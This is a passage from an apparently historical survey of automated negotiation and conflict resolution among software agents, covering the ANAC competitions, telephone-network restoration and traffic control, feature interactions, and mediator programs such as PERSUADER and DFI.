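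Some tactics depend on factors other than time. A resource-dependent agent concedes faster as it runs short of something it needs, such as money or alternative suppliers. An imitative agent copies the other side's recent concessions, so it concedes less when the other side does. An agent can combine several tactics and change the mix during the negotiation. If a contract has several terms, such as price, quality and delivery date, the agent scores each term and rates the offer by the weighted sum of those scores.

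These tactics address the objections about information and computing power, but two agents may miss a deal that would suit both, or settle on one when another would be better for both. The formulas do not guide them towards the deal with the largest product of utilities.

In *Agent-Based Business Process Management*, Jennings, Faratin and colleagues described ADEPT, a system they developed with British Telecom (BT) and applied to how BT prepared customer quotes for network services. Several departments contribute to a quote, and each controls its own staff and information systems. ADEPT represents the departments with agents that provide services to each other. An agent cannot order another to provide a service, so the two must first negotiate a service level agreement, which sets the terms for the work.

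One service is designing a customer's network. The agent responsible analyses the customer's requirements, arranges a survey of the equipment on the customer's premises if necessary, and draws up the design. Other agents can contract for a single use of a service, regular use at known times, or use on demand up to a maximum volume. If work runs late, the provider can reschedule it, renegotiate the agreement or end the service. Departments may use different names for the same thing, so the agents need a way to translate their terms before they can bargain.

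ADEPT kept some hierarchy among its agents. An agent could have subordinates, as a legal department has lawyers. A subordinate also negotiated, but it could not refuse a proposal outright and had to keep making counterproposals until both sides agreed. Agents of equal standing could refuse, and they bargained by exchanging proposals, whereas PERSUADER, the labour-contract program, also tried to change the parties' minds by argument.

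### Negotiation competitions

Since 2010, researchers have tested such strategies against each other in the Automated Negotiating Agents Competition (ANAC). In its standard format, two agents take turns making offers on several issues before a deadline. As *MiCRO for Multilateral Negotiations* (2025) explains, each agent has a fixed utility function that the other cannot see. The format therefore drops the assumption of full information used for the postmen.

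*The Automated Negotiating Agents Competition (ANAC) 2025 Challenges and Results* (Aydoğan, Baarslag and colleagues, 2026) reports that the competition began with 7 participants and had attracted more than 850 in total by 2025. The 2025 edition drew 142 researchers in 42 teams. In its main league, one agent negotiated with several others in turn, and the value of each deal depended on the rest. For example, a job hunter bargains with several employers over salary and office days but can take only the best offer. An agent has to judge how hard to press the current employer without knowing what the next will offer.

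Two agents tied for first place with a score of 0.399. One, RUFL, searched a tree of possible future deals to a limited depth. The other, SAC Agent, conceded over time as Faratin's agents did, but set the pace by reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error. The older tactics are also still used under their own names. ANAC's *Tournament 18922 Results* (2026) lists a "Boulware" agent first and a "Linear" one third in a five-agent run on the competition's site in May 2026. The Boulware agent scored 0 in at least a quarter of its negotiations and 10,000, the top score, in at least another quarter, roughly as one would expect of an agent that holds out until the last moment.

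In the supply chain league, agents run simulated factories and negotiate with many suppliers and customers at once. Aydoğan and colleagues reported that in 2025, for the second year in a row, the winners relied more on rules of thumb about the market than on elaborate models of their opponents. Every finalist from 2020 to 2024 had been able to beat the previous year's winner, but in 2025 the 2024 winner of the simpler track again had the highest score. Progress there may be slowing, at least while the rules stay the same.

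Zlotkin and Rosenschein had looked for rules under which agents gain nothing by lying, but ANAC's *Automated Negotiation League (ANL) 2026* (2026) made deception the main challenge and rewarded it. In its example, Anna and Bart divide a basket of fruit. Anna likes cherries best and bananas least, but pretends to like bananas best. She then "gives up" the bananas to Bart, who does like them best, and takes the apples and cherries in return.

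Each agent scored up to 1 for the deal, and the two shared one more point according to how well each had guessed the other's preferences. The organisers scored each guess by its rank correlation with the true preferences, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. If A's guess about B scores 0.8 and B's guess about A scores 0.4, A gets 0.8/(0.8 + 0.4) = 2/3 of the point and B gets 1/3. An agent therefore gains by hiding its own preferences and guessing its opponent's accurately. The official competition included 32 agents, according to ANAC's *Automated Negotiation League* (2026), and ended in Bremen in August. In a separate league, 19 agents bargained with people through offers and free text (ANAC, *Human-Agent Negotiation*, 2026). For 2027, ANAC (2026) plans to add a league in which a program and a person negotiate as a team against a third party.

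It is unclear how much we can learn about real markets from success in these contests. *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* (de Avila-Armenta, Aquino-Ibarra and colleagues, 2026) recounts that MiCRO, a strategy that neither learns nor models its opponent, beat the strongest agents from four editions of the competition. MiCRO goes down its list of possible offers from best to worst, and makes a new one only if the opponent has made at least as many different offers. Like the postmen's protocol, it concedes in small steps and depends on the opponent doing the same.

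For their own tournament, de Avila-Armenta and colleagues simulated a freight market in which shippers and carriers negotiate prices in parallel. Under their strict version of the concession rule, an agent that took back a concession forfeited the negotiation. Unlike in ANAC's two-party contests, a deal did not guarantee business, because a matching procedure then paired each shipper with at most one carrier, based on the prices they had agreed. They tested nine specialised negotiating programs against each other, and also tested nine language models of up to 72 billion parameters. The language models lost 32 of 36 comparisons with the two strongest programs and won none.

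No program did best in every condition. One carrier had learned to bargain solely through isolated two-party negotiations, where it learned to get a good price but never had to compete with other carriers for a customer. It beat all eight rivals when carriers were scarce, but when shippers were scarce, the share of negotiations in which it won any business fell from 62% to 16%.

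## Conflicts between regions of a telephone network, 1986–1998

Unlike the postmen in the bargaining theory, the controller of a telephone region often doesn't know what each deal is worth to it, because a long-distance circuit crosses several regions and a bad choice may do harm in one that the controller cannot observe. From 1986, researchers working on communication networks therefore studied how an agent can find out what harm its choice would do to other agents while it can still change that choice.

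### Why telephone networks suited the problem

Large networks were already divided into regions, each with its own control centre, but circuits crossed the borders. Meyer and Conry (1989), in *Northeast Artificial Intelligence Consortium Annual Report*, described the European part of the US military's Defense Communication System, which linked about 200 sites in an irregular mesh. Eight to twelve control centres managed the system together, each typically responsible for ten to twenty sites. A centre could allocate the links inside its own region, but two centres had to agree on the use of a link that crossed their border.

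The details of such a network change constantly, so Meyer and Conry thought it difficult, if not impossible, to keep a complete and accurate picture of it at every centre. They designed agents to help the human controllers assess the network's performance, locate faults and restore service.

Telecommunications became one of the main areas where researchers tried to apply DAI to real systems. In 1994 no telecommunications company had a system in service that could be called DAI-based, though researchers in the area expected the first within five years. The evidence from this period therefore comes from prototypes and simulations.

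### Plans in fragments

Susan Conry and Robert Meyer of Clarkson University worked with Victor Lesser on the third task, restoring service on permanent circuits reserved for particular users. After a cable breaks, the agents have to find new routes for all the disrupted circuits, using spare channels, channels freed by the broken circuits, and channels they may take from other traffic.

Ordinary routing programs find the shortest route for one circuit at a time. Meyer and Conry rejected this approach because the shortest route for one circuit may use up a link that another cannot do without. They wanted to restore as many circuits as possible, even if some took longer routes. In their network, links could not be divided or shared, and a circuit worked only while it held every link along its route.

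The agents first generate plans. Each plan for a circuit consists of plan fragments, and one agent carries out each fragment, for example by connecting two links inside its own region. The agents then choose among the plans by multistage negotiation, which works roughly as follows:

1. Each agent works out which of its fragments exclude each other because they need the same link.
2. It commits provisionally to fragments that it can carry out together, and asks other agents to commit to the fragments that complete those plans.
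3. An agent that receives a request either agrees or reports what agreeing would do to its other circuits.
4. Agents revise their provisional choices in light of these reports and ask again.
5. If no combination of plans restores every circuit, the agents drop one or more circuits and look for plans that restore the rest.

According to Lesser's *Coordination in Distributed Problem-Solving Networks*, a prototype for allocating shared resources was ready by September 1989. The main account of the method, *Multistage negotiation for distributed constraint satisfaction* (Conry, Kuwabara and colleagues, 1991), presented it for networks of semi-autonomous agents with limited communication and no central control. Each agent learns enough about how its choices affect other parts of the network to choose well, without learning the state of the whole network.

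### Two broken circuits and one scarce link

Suppose a network has four regions: West, North, Centre and East. A fire destroys a cable and breaks two circuits. One connects a hospital in West to a laboratory in East, and the other connects a bank in Centre to its head office in East. Only one free channel remains between Centre and East. The agents find three plans.

| Plan | Circuit | Route | Needs the Centre–East link? |
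|---|---|---|---|
| H1 | Hospital | West, Centre, East | Yes |
| H2 | Hospital | West, North, East | No |
| B1 | Bank | Centre, East | Yes |

West is responsible for the hospital's circuit and Centre for the bank's. West chooses H1 because it is shorter, provisionally reserves its own link to Centre, and asks Centre to commit to the rest. Centre has provisionally promised the scarce link to the bank, whose only plan is B1, so it replies that accepting H1 would leave the bank without a circuit.

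West has an alternative, so it releases its link to Centre and asks North to commit to H2. North agrees because it has no competing use for its links. East, which shares control of both links at its border, also agrees. Centre and East then confirm B1, and both circuits work again. A program that gave the hospital the shortest route would have cut off the bank.

To avoid this, West needed to know only that using H1 would mean losing another circuit, not where the bank was or which links Centre had considered. Needing so little information matters more as the number of circuits grows. With ten broken circuits and three plans for each, there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 combinations, but no agent has to list them all. Each considers only combinations of its own fragments and what the others have reported about theirs.

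This works only if the commitments are provisional. If West's first choice had been final, it would have done the same kind of damage as the first award in the contract net's two-task example.

If the fire has also cut the link between North and East, H2 is impossible. Centre then reports that H1 would leave the bank without a circuit, and West reports that the hospital has no other plan. Together these reports show that the agents can restore only one circuit, so they stop looking for a way to restore both and drop one.

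If only one of two circuits can be restored, the method's aim of restoring as many as possible doesn't determine which to choose. Designers need a further rule, such as a ranking of users by importance. The method also relies on the regions' reports being true, which Meyer and Conry could reasonably assume because the US military owned all the regions in their network.

*Practical Negotiation Strategies* argues that negotiation among cooperative agents is mostly "informing", and that the hard part is identifying the right information. In the example, the one useful fact was that the bank had no second plan.

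### Telling alternatives from parts of one plan

An agent has to know which of the requests it receives belong together before it can negotiate. This is hard because each agent in Meyer and Conry's network represents a whole region, not a single switch, and a sensible route may enter the region at one site, leave it, and enter it again at another.

In one example, agent B can contribute to two plans for the same circuit. One plan uses two of B's fragments and the other uses only the first of them. An observer with a map of the network would see that B can carry out either the first fragment alone or both, but B knows only that it has received two requests concerning one circuit. If it treats the two fragments as alternatives, it may commit to the second without the first, which is useless. If it treats them as parts of one plan, it may tie up links that it doesn't need.

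Meyer and Conry solved this with support names, labels that travel with the requests and let each agent relate its local actions to the plans that depend on them. With each label, an agent passes on a description of the goal and the current state of the plan. Two different plans may still look the same to an agent if they use the same fragments in its region, but this does no harm because the agent would do the same work in either case.

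They tested plan generation on simulated networks arranged in a line, a ring and a tightly connected pattern, and compared it with other ways of generating plans. They concluded that agents could build the plans by exchanging a limited amount of information, without any agent having to assemble a complete plan. These experiments support the first stage of the method but don't measure how many circuits the later negotiation would save.

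According to Meyer and Conry, the contract net could not have done this job because it gives an agent no way to reason about taking part in the same plan twice. NOAH, an earlier distributed planner, did let agents reason about this, but only if every agent had complete and accurate information about the overall plan.

The agents at one control centre could also disagree about the state of the network. For example, the agent that locates faults might suspect a link that the agent restoring service still considers sound. Meyer and Conry gave the agents at a centre a common knowledge base and a truth maintenance system to manage it. The system stores one default set of beliefs shared by all the agents, plus an overlay for each agent that records only the beliefs on which that agent differs. It can therefore switch quickly from one agent's view to another's without forcing them to agree.

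### What became of multistage negotiation

Multistage negotiation was well known among DAI researchers for a time. *Conceptual Introduction to AgenTalk*, which presents a language for programming how agents coordinate, names two established protocols, the contract net for allocating tasks and multistage negotiation for allocating resources under constraints that span the whole network.

Meyer and Conry moved on to a more general planner between 1991 and 1996. They explained in *Cooperative Intelligent Systems for Communication Network Management* (2001) that modern digital networks and changing conditions called for new strategies. They represented a planning problem as a set of constraints and divided the search for a solution among agents. An agent should solve a problem alone if the problem lies within its own area, and involve other agents only when the solution needs links they control.

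They tested the new planner mainly on a version of the blocks world, a standard AI exercise in which robots rearrange blocks on tables, with groups of two to ten agents whose searches overlapped to varying degrees. They also used it to decide when each link in a communication network should be active, with two, four and six agents. This brought the work back to networks, and the planner solved the problem, but the task was scheduling links rather than restoring broken circuits.

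A second link to later research is Kazuhiro Kuwabara, who co-wrote both the 1991 paper and *The Distributed Constraint Satisfaction Problem* (Yokoo, Durfee and colleagues, 1998). The 1998 paper gave a general form to problems whose variables and constraints are spread among several agents. In the circuit example, each broken circuit would be a variable, its possible plans the values, and the scarce link a constraint that forbids choosing H1 and B1 together.

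### Six strategies for traffic control

In 1989 Adler, Davis, Weihmayer and Worrest of GTE Laboratories, the research arm of a large American telephone company, described agents that dealt with congestion instead of broken circuits. (This Davis is not the Davis of the contract net.) Congestion occurs when demand is excessive in some parts of the network, for example when thousands of people call the same city after a storm. The agents were all of the same kind, and each was responsible for a separate part of the network.

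A region can relieve congestion by sending calls around the overloaded switches or by turning some calls away at the start. Either measure can harm a neighbouring region. For example, the eastern and western controllers might both plan to send their overflow through the same switch. Either plan would work alone, but the switch can take the extra traffic from only one of them.

The GTE group described two ways to coordinate such plans. In conflict-driven plan merging, each agent makes its own plan, and the agents reconcile their plans after a conflict occurs. In shared plan development, the agents develop and refine their plans together from the top down, which lets them avoid conflicts before the details are fixed. For example, the two controllers might first agree that only one of them will use the switch, then each work out the details for its own region.

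Whether it is more efficient to develop a plan together or to merge separate plans depends largely on how often the plans conflict. If developing a plan together takes 4 messages every time, and merging takes 12 but only when there is a conflict, merging takes fewer messages on average as long as fewer than one plan in three runs into a conflict. Merging also wastes the work that went into anything the agents have to discard.

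The agents could choose among six strategies for settling a conflict, which Liu and Barber, in *Selection of Conflict Resolution Strategies in Dynamically Organized Sensible Agent-Based Systems*, listed in 1998. In the usual sense of the terms, the strategies would resolve the conflict over the switch like this:

- **Priority convention.** A rule fixed beforehand determines who gives way. For example, the region where congestion began first may use the switch.
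- **Self-modification**, or independence. One controller changes its own plan without asking anything of the other.
- **Mutual accommodation.** Both controllers change their plans, for example by each sending only half of their overflow through the switch.
- **Negotiation.** The controllers might agree that one uses the switch for the first hour and the other after that.
- **Arbitration.** A third controller decides which of the two may use the switch.
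- **Centralization.** One agent takes over the planning for everyone involved in the conflict.

Arbitration and centralization both give one agent authority over a conflict, but an arbitrator decides the dispute, while a central planner draws up the plan. Centralization resembles RAND's method of choosing one aircraft to replan, except that the central planner can also change the other agents' plans.

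### Choosing by load

The GTE agents chose a strategy based on the network's performance. They used arbitration when traffic was heavy, and could try negotiation and the other strategies when it was light.

One reason for such a rule is that arbitration takes a small, predictable number of messages. Two controllers each send a plan to the arbitrator and get an answer, four messages in all. Negotiation takes two messages per round for an unknown number of rounds, during which callers hear the busy tone. Suppose negotiating takes nine seconds longer than arbitration but finds a plan that saves 300 calls over the next hour. If the network loses 2 calls a second during the delay, negotiation loses 18 calls and saves 300. At 100 calls a second it loses 900, so arbitration would have been better.

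Heavy traffic probably also leaves less to negotiate about, because when every neighbouring switch is nearly full, neither side has many alternative routes to offer. But a bad ruling does the most damage in a busy network, so the rule makes sense only if the arbitrator can decide reasonably well from the hurried reports of two controllers.

Liu and Barber reported the GTE rule without performance figures, so their account is better evidence of how the designers reasoned than of how much the network gained from switching strategies.

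### More than one reason to switch

Liu and Barber thought that agents that reorganise while running need to consider more than load. Their "Sensible Agents" could work at four levels of autonomy: command-driven, master, consensus and locally autonomous. An agent has a level for each of its goals, so a controller could be the master in relieving congestion at a border, follow another agent's orders on repairs, and decide alone about a switch that no other agent uses.

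They proposed three criteria for choosing a strategy:

- The first is the kind of conflict, which may be over goals, plans or beliefs. If two controllers disagree about whether a link works, for example, splitting the difference makes no sense, and a test of the link would help more than an exchange of offers.
- The second is the agent's role. A command-driven agent has little to negotiate about, because it doesn't control the decision.
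- The third is the agent's own preference among the possible solutions, judged from its local view.

Agents then compare combinations of a solution and a strategy for reaching it. In simplified form, Liu and Barber's estimate is:

total value = (w₁ × utility of the solution) − (w₂ × cost of modification) − (w₃ × cost of the strategy)

The three weights set how much each item counts, though Liu and Barber noted that the real relationship may not be linear. Suppose w₁ and w₂ are both 1, and the western controller gives the cost of the strategy a weight of 1 on a busy day and 0.5 on a quiet one. The controller has estimated the following values.

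| | Utility | Cost of modification | Cost of strategy | Total, busy day | Total, quiet day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negotiation | 10 | 2 | 5 | 3 | 5.5 |
| Arbitration | 8 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 4.5 |
| Self-modification | 5 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The controller chooses arbitration on the busy day and negotiation on the quiet one, so GTE's rule is a special case of the formula. The formula can also lead to a choice that the load rule would not. If the western controller has an alternative route that is nearly as good, the utility of self-modification rises to 9 and its cost of modification falls to 1, for a total of 8. The controller should then use the other route, whatever the traffic.

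To use the formula, an agent has to guess what negotiation will yield before it negotiates, and two agents that estimate separately may choose different strategies for the same conflict. They would then need some way to agree on which strategy to use. Liu and Barber's paper was a one-page proposal and did not test the formula.

Barber continued this work with Cheryl Martin. In research published in 2006, they let running agents change who made the decisions about a goal and who had to carry them out. These agents performed better under changing conditions than agents with a fixed arrangement.

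### When callers want different things

Conflicts in a telephone network also arise between its users. Griffeth and Velthuijsen's *Proposal for FIPA*, which builds on work they published in 1994, considers a caller with an unlisted number who telephones someone with caller identification. The caller has arranged to keep the number secret, but the person called has arranged to see it. Engineers call this kind of interference between services a feature interaction.

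The usual remedy for a conflict between services was to decide which one takes precedence. Griffeth and Velthuijsen instead asked what each subscriber wanted to achieve. They assumed that the caller is willing to be identified but doesn't want to give out the number, and that the person being called only wants to know who is calling. The network can satisfy both by delivering the caller's name.

In one design, each party to a call has its own agent, including the telephone company if the call uses its resources. A proposal is a set of operations for the network to carry out, such as connecting two telephones or asking a caller for a code. The agents share a hierarchy of goals with these operations at the bottom. A goal may consist of several parts that are all necessary, or there may be several ways to achieve it. For example, the network can achieve the goal "identify the caller" by delivering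 either the number or the name.

An agent that receives an unacceptable proposal works up through the hierarchy to infer what goal the proposal serves, then down to find another way to achieve it that its own user would accept. It offers this as a counterproposal. For example, the caller's agent can reply to a request for the number by offering the name.

### The key and the forwarded call

A second example shows why intentions matter. Ken has protected his telephone line with a key, a code that callers must enter before his phone rings. Fay has forwarded her calls to Ken's line. A friend who calls Fay is asked for a code and may not know it, or even whose it is.

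Whether the friend should need the code depends on why Ken and Fay set up their services. Griffeth and Velthuijsen considered two purposes for each.

| | Ken's key protects the line from unauthorised callers | Ken's key lets him choose whom he talks to |
|---|---|---|
| Fay is at Ken's house | Code needed | No code needed |
| Fay wants Ken to take her calls | Code needed | Code needed |

In one case out of four, the agents can connect the call without a code and still respect both intentions. Ken's agent can infer that the proposed connection is for a call to Fay, and Ken's wish to choose his own callers does not apply to Fay's. A rule that always demanded the code would block this call needlessly, and one that always waived it would be wrong in the other three cases.

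If the code is needed, Ken's agent proposes a plan to ask for it and then make the connection. The call still fails if the friend doesn't have the code. Griffeth and Velthuijsen's method sets up a call whenever the agents can find operations that everyone accepts, and it never overrides a user. The call doesn't go through if a caller with an unlisted number also refuses to give a name and the other person insists on knowing who is calling.

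Users don't have to foresee every combination of services. They mark each of a small number of goals as acceptable or unacceptable, and the marking can vary by state, so a connection may be acceptable when the line is idle and unacceptable when it is busy. This keeps the computation manageable, but users cannot say that they prefer a name but would settle for a city. Unlike the postmen, the agents cannot rank one acceptable proposal above another. They also depend on the designers having put the right goals in the hierarchy, since they cannot offer an alternative that isn't there.

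Later telephony designs let users write their own policies for handling calls instead of giving them a fixed set of services. Policies can clash just as services can, so these designs still needed a way to detect and settle conflicts during a call.

Griffeth and Velthuijsen compared three ways for agents to negotiate. The agents could talk to each other directly. They could send proposals through a negotiator, which passes them on to everyone who must approve them and checks whether the parties have agreed. Or they could give an arbitrator their users' complete instructions and let it find a solution. Griffeth and Velthuijsen chose the negotiator because people may not want to reveal all their preferences to any third party. This arrangement also lets an agent get better results by being smarter than the others. Griffeth and Velthuijsen acknowledged that agents, or even negotiators, might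 try to take advantage of the other parties, and they left that problem open.

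## Mediators and arbitrators, 1987–1998

Griffeth and Velthuijsen's negotiator passed proposals between telephone users but made none of its own. In other systems of the period, a third party proposed the settlement, argued for it or imposed it. Such a third party is still not a superior, because it has no say over the agents' work outside their disputes. Its power depends on who calls it in, what information it has and whether its decision is binding.

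### PERSUADER and the airframe dispute

PERSUADER, a program by Katia Sycara, mediated between a company and its union. *Persuasive Argumentation in Resolution of Collective Bargaining Impasses* (Sycara-Cyranski, 1985), an early account under her former name, models the program on human mediators, who usually come in when contract talks reach an impasse and try to get both sides to accept a contract without a strike. The program stops when both sides accept or when it has made a set number of proposals, a limit that represents the strike deadline.

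Sycara (1988), in *Patching up Old Plans*, described how the program handles a dispute at Thompson Inc., a maker of aeroplane frames.

| | Union wants | Company wants | First draft | Revised draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wage increase | 15% | none | 12% | 10.5% |
| Pension increase | 7% | none | 5% | 3.5% |
| Subcontracting | none | unlimited | for limited periods | for limited periods |
| Promotions and layoffs | strict seniority | company's own criteria | seniority and ability | seniority and ability |

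It works as follows:

1. It searches its memory for contracts that Thompson's competitors have signed and finds none. It therefore starts from the contract of Baker Inc., which makes car chassis in Oregon and gave 10% on wages and 4% on pensions. Baker's contract has no clause on promotions and layoffs, so the program takes one from a maker of steel cases.
2. It corrects for differences between the industries and regions, which raises the increases to 12% and 5%.
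3. It checks whether Thompson can afford this, and finds that it can't. But a maker of truck frames in the same position had passed the extra cost on to its customers. The market for airframes is not sensitive to price, so the program leaves the figures alone.
4. It finds that Thompson has had losses of 3% in recent years. No past case helps, so it applies a rule that cuts each increase by half the percentage lost, or 1.5 points.
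5. It looks for past contracts of this kind that went wrong. In one, a company had subcontracted work instead of recalling workers it had laid off. The union's complaint failed because the clause limited only how long subcontracting could last, but the arbitrator's award included wording that would have protected the workers.

Sycara preferred past cases to rules because a real contract reflects how its terms affect each other, and because the parties find a precedent more convincing. PERSUADER combines past cases with preference analysis, which estimates how much each side values each term. *Resolving Goal Conflicts via Negotiation* (Sycara, 1988) explains that these estimates let the program propose new compromises.

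### Changing what a party wants

According to *Problem Restructuring in Negotiation*, a later article on the program, PERSUADER negotiates separately with the company and the union. If one of them rejects a proposal, the program can change the proposal or try to change the party's opinion of it. Victor (1993), in *Negotiation Between Distributed Agents in a Concurrent Engineering System*, explained Sycara's method in terms of a party's payoff, which is roughly a weighted sum:

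payoff = (w₁ × u₁) + (w₂ × u₂) + …

Here u is how satisfactory the party finds a term, and w is how important that term is to the party. An argument can be meant to change either number.

Suppose the union accepts any contract with a payoff of at least 0.6. It gives wages a weight of 0.6 and job security a weight of 0.4, and it rates the proposal 0.4 on wages and 0.8 on security. The payoff is 0.24 + 0.32 = 0.56, so the union refuses. PERSUADER can argue that higher wages would make the company uncompetitive and lead to layoffs. If this argument reverses the union's weights, the payoff rises to 0.16 + 0.48 = 0.64. Alternatively, it can point out that similar unions settled for the same increase. If this raises the union's rating of the wage offer to 0.5, the payoff is 0.30 + 0.32 = 0.62. In either case, the union accepts the unchanged contract.

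Sycara-Cyranski ranked six types of argument, from weakest to strongest:

1. An appeal to a universal principle, for example that a wage does not allow a decent standard of living.
2. An appeal to a "minor standard", a reason to depart from what is usual in the industry, such as dangerous work.
3. An appeal to prevailing practice, the most common argument in labour mediation.
4. A counterexample from the party's own past contracts.
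5. An appeal to self-interest, for example that promotion by seniority reduces staff turnover.
6. A threat, above all of a strike.

The order can change with the party. An appeal to principle carries more weight with a company that cares about its public image.

The mediator also learns from failed arguments. In one of Sycara-Cyranski's examples, a textile company refuses to adopt seniority, and the mediator argues that seniority improves morale and so lowers costs. The company replies that many of its key employees are junior and would be laid off first. The mediator then recalls a case in which the union had exempted key employees in return for extra seniority for its own officers, and the company accepts those terms.

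PERSUADER's proposals aren't binding, but a mediator that can change what the parties want has considerable power. It aims for agreement, which isn't necessarily fair. In Sycara-Cyranski's account, when employees threaten to leak news of health violations at a food plant, the mediator's job is to convince the company that they mean it. Sycara's dissertation on the program, *Resolving Adversarial Conflicts*, used hypothetical negotiations. This work is good evidence that PERSUADER can construct plausible contracts and arguments, but it doesn't show that a real union would accept them.

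### A stock of advice in every agent

Engineers who design a product together share a goal but often disagree about how to reach it. Victor retold Sycara's example of an aerodynamics agent and a structural agent designing a turbine blade. A longer blade makes the engine more efficient but is under more stress.

Mark Klein worked with Stephen Lu on conflicts of this kind, and studied how people settle them when they design solar houses and computer networks. Klein (1990), in *Conflict resolution in cooperative design*, modelled a program on these groups. Its central idea is that knowing how to resolve conflicts is a skill in its own right, separate from knowing how to design. Every design agent therefore carries an identical component, a resolver, which contains classes of conflict and general advice for each. For the turbine blade, the resolver might work like this:

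1. The agent that first detects the conflict takes the lead, and its resolver questions the design agents to classify the conflict. Here, two agents want different values for one feature.
2. The resolver looks up the advice for that class, such as "find another way to achieve the goal behind one of the values".
3. It asks more questions to turn the advice into a plan. The structural agent replies that it wants a short blade to limit stress, and that a lighter alloy would also do this.
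4. It ranks the possible plans, favouring those that are specific and change the design least.
5. It suggests the best plan to the design agents, which make the final decision.

The classes form a hierarchy, with general ones at the top and field-specific ones at the bottom. The resolver starts with the most specific class that fits and moves up if the advice fails. General advice covers more conflicts but usually takes more work to apply. If a plan causes a new conflict, the resolver handles it the same way, even if this means examining its own reasons for the earlier suggestion.

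Klein's system designed local computer networks. It had six agents for concerns such as security, reliability and cost, and 115 classes of conflict. The third party here was a body of knowledge that any agent could use when needed, and its advice wasn't binding. Klein assumed that the agents would sacrifice their own preferences for the best overall design. Victor's account of the evaluation describes the system's parts but not how often its advice worked.

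### An arbitrator that mostly watches

K. J. Werkman's Designer Fabricator Interpreter (DFI) had a separate arbitrator agent. DFI dealt with beam-to-column connections in steel buildings, and its other agents represented the designer, the fabricator that makes the parts and the erector that puts them up. The user proposed a connection and named a key issue, such as strength, that the agents had to preserve or improve.

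The arbitrator has a map of which issues matter to which agent and how they relate, but not the agents' detailed knowledge. To understand an objection, it has to ask the agent. Its powers increase as the talks get into difficulty:

- At the start, it gives the first turn to the agent that the user's proposal harms most.
- During the talks, it warns an agent if a new proposal would cause it problems, and gives it a chance to respond.
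- If the same agents keep making the same proposals, it tries to persuade one of them to relax or drop an issue.
- If that fails, it decides the matter itself by a policy that the designers have set beforehand.
- If the proposals don't converge within six rounds, it stops the talks and returns control to the user.

In a dispute that Victor described, the user proposes an "endplate" connection and says strength matters most. The erector objects that it is hard to put up and proposes a "plates-tee", which is also stronger. The designer accepts, and the strength of the plates-tee becomes the new minimum, which rules out weaker alternatives and brings the agents closer to agreement. The fabricator then objects to the cost of materials and proposes welding the beam directly to the column. This keeps the strength, and the designer accepts it too. The arbitrator only decides whose turn it is and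 notices when two agents agree.

DFI's arbitrator acts as a chair, a mediator and an arbitrator at different stages. Its decision can bind the agents but not the user, who chooses the connection at the end.

### Seven agents and a steam condenser

Susan Lander and Lesser left the choice of method to the design agents. Their framework briefly analyzes each conflict, records which agents and values are involved, and notifies the agents concerned. The agents then choose from a shared set of strategies. They can compromise on the disputed value, look in memory for a set of values that worked before, or revise their goals and search for a new solution. The best choice depends on how serious the conflict is, how flexible the agents are, and how much work they have put into the current design.

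They tried the framework on steam condensers. Each of several agents designs one component, such as the pump, the motor or the heat exchanger, and another looks after the total weight and cost. The components have to fit together; for example, the pump and the heat exchanger must be designed for the same water flow rate. Each agent first proposes its preferred design, because selfish proposals become harder to make later, when other decisions limit the options.

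The agents rate each proposal from "infeasible" to "excellent". One possible rule accepts a proposal if every agent rates it at least "fair" and the average is at least "good". If "fair" counts as 2, "good" as 3 and "excellent" as 4, ratings of 3 and 2 fail, while ratings of 4 and 2 pass with an average of 3, as do ratings of 3 and 3. Designers must decide whether to prefer 3 and 3, which is better for the worse-off agent.

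Lesser (1995), in *Coordinated Negotiated Search*, reported that a seven-agent version outperformed an existing design system that used the same knowledge without negotiation. This is the most useful comparison from these projects because only the organisation differed. But the report's summary gives no figures, so it's unclear how large the advantage was or how much computing time it required.

### One blade, three outcomes

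The turbine blade shows how the methods differ. Suppose the aerodynamics agent wants a 50 cm steel blade but would accept 44 cm, while the structural agent wants 40 cm but would accept 46 cm.

- **Compromise.** The agents settle on 45 cm. This takes little work, but neither gets what it wanted, and it is possible only because their ranges overlap. If the structural agent could accept no more than 42 cm, no length would suit both.
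- **A new solution.** The agents go back to their main goals, which are efficiency and low stress. Suppose that stress is proportional to the blade's length times the density of its metal. In an alloy that is 20% lighter than steel, a 50 cm blade has the same stress as a 40 cm steel one, because 50 × 0.8 = 40. Both agents get what they want, but they have to search for this solution, and a cost agent may object to the alloy.
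- **Arbitration.** The arbitrator applies a policy, such as "safety before efficiency", and chooses 40 cm in steel. This is quick and certain to end the dispute, but the aerodynamics agent gets nothing. An arbitrator that knows only the two proposed lengths would never find the alloy.

Arbitration therefore makes most sense when the agents have already looked for a better solution and failed, or when delay is harmful, as GTE's engineers thought it was in a busy telephone network.

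### How much does a third party need to know?

To find the alloy, a mediator would have to know why each agent wanted its length. Design agents in one company can give it their reasons, but rival companies may refuse. A mediator that learns from the parties' reactions instead, as PERSUADER does, is open to manipulation, since a union that pretends to care only about wages will get a better wage offer.

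Shared conflict knowledge is also hard to maintain. When a new agent joins DFI, it must describe its issues to the arbitrator so the arbitrator can add them to its map. This supports Polat's objection to shared rules. The objection is weaker against Klein's general advice, which applies in any field, but a new agent must still be able to answer the resolver's questions.

In Polat's alternative, NEPTUNE, each agent uses its private knowledge of conflicts to choose the response that suits it best. It may narrow the range of acceptable designs, propose an alternative or select one already on offer. Besides its easier maintenance, Polat also favored this design because people settle conflicts this way and because the group can carry on if one agent fails. Polat applied NEPTUNE to laying out an office and choosing the parts of a personal computer. With private methods, however, the structural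 and aerodynamics agents might both wait for alternatives, and no shared rule would break the deadlock.

Carl Hewitt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had made a broader case against central decision-makers in the mid-1980s. He was writing about open systems, such as a network of offices, whose parts come and go and answer to different people. He anticipated Jennings's points that a central decision-maker is a bottleneck and is hard to keep informed. He also argued that the parts of an open system cannot see each other's internal workings and that their records contradict each other, so logic alone cannot derive one right answer from them. Hewitt proposed that the participants instead collect and debate the evidence for and against each option, then decide based on the evidence they have.

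This is a strong argument against one permanent arbiter for a whole system, but a weaker one against an arbitrator chosen by two parties for one dispute, who needs only the facts that bear on that dispute. *Coping with conflict in cooperative knowledge-based systems* (1997) argued that no single theory would cover real conflicts, and combined four methods in a system for designing buildings. The agents could inquire into the facts, use arbitration, persuade each other or accommodate each other, and if one method failed, they tried the next. The best order depended on the application.

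### From mediators to arguing agents

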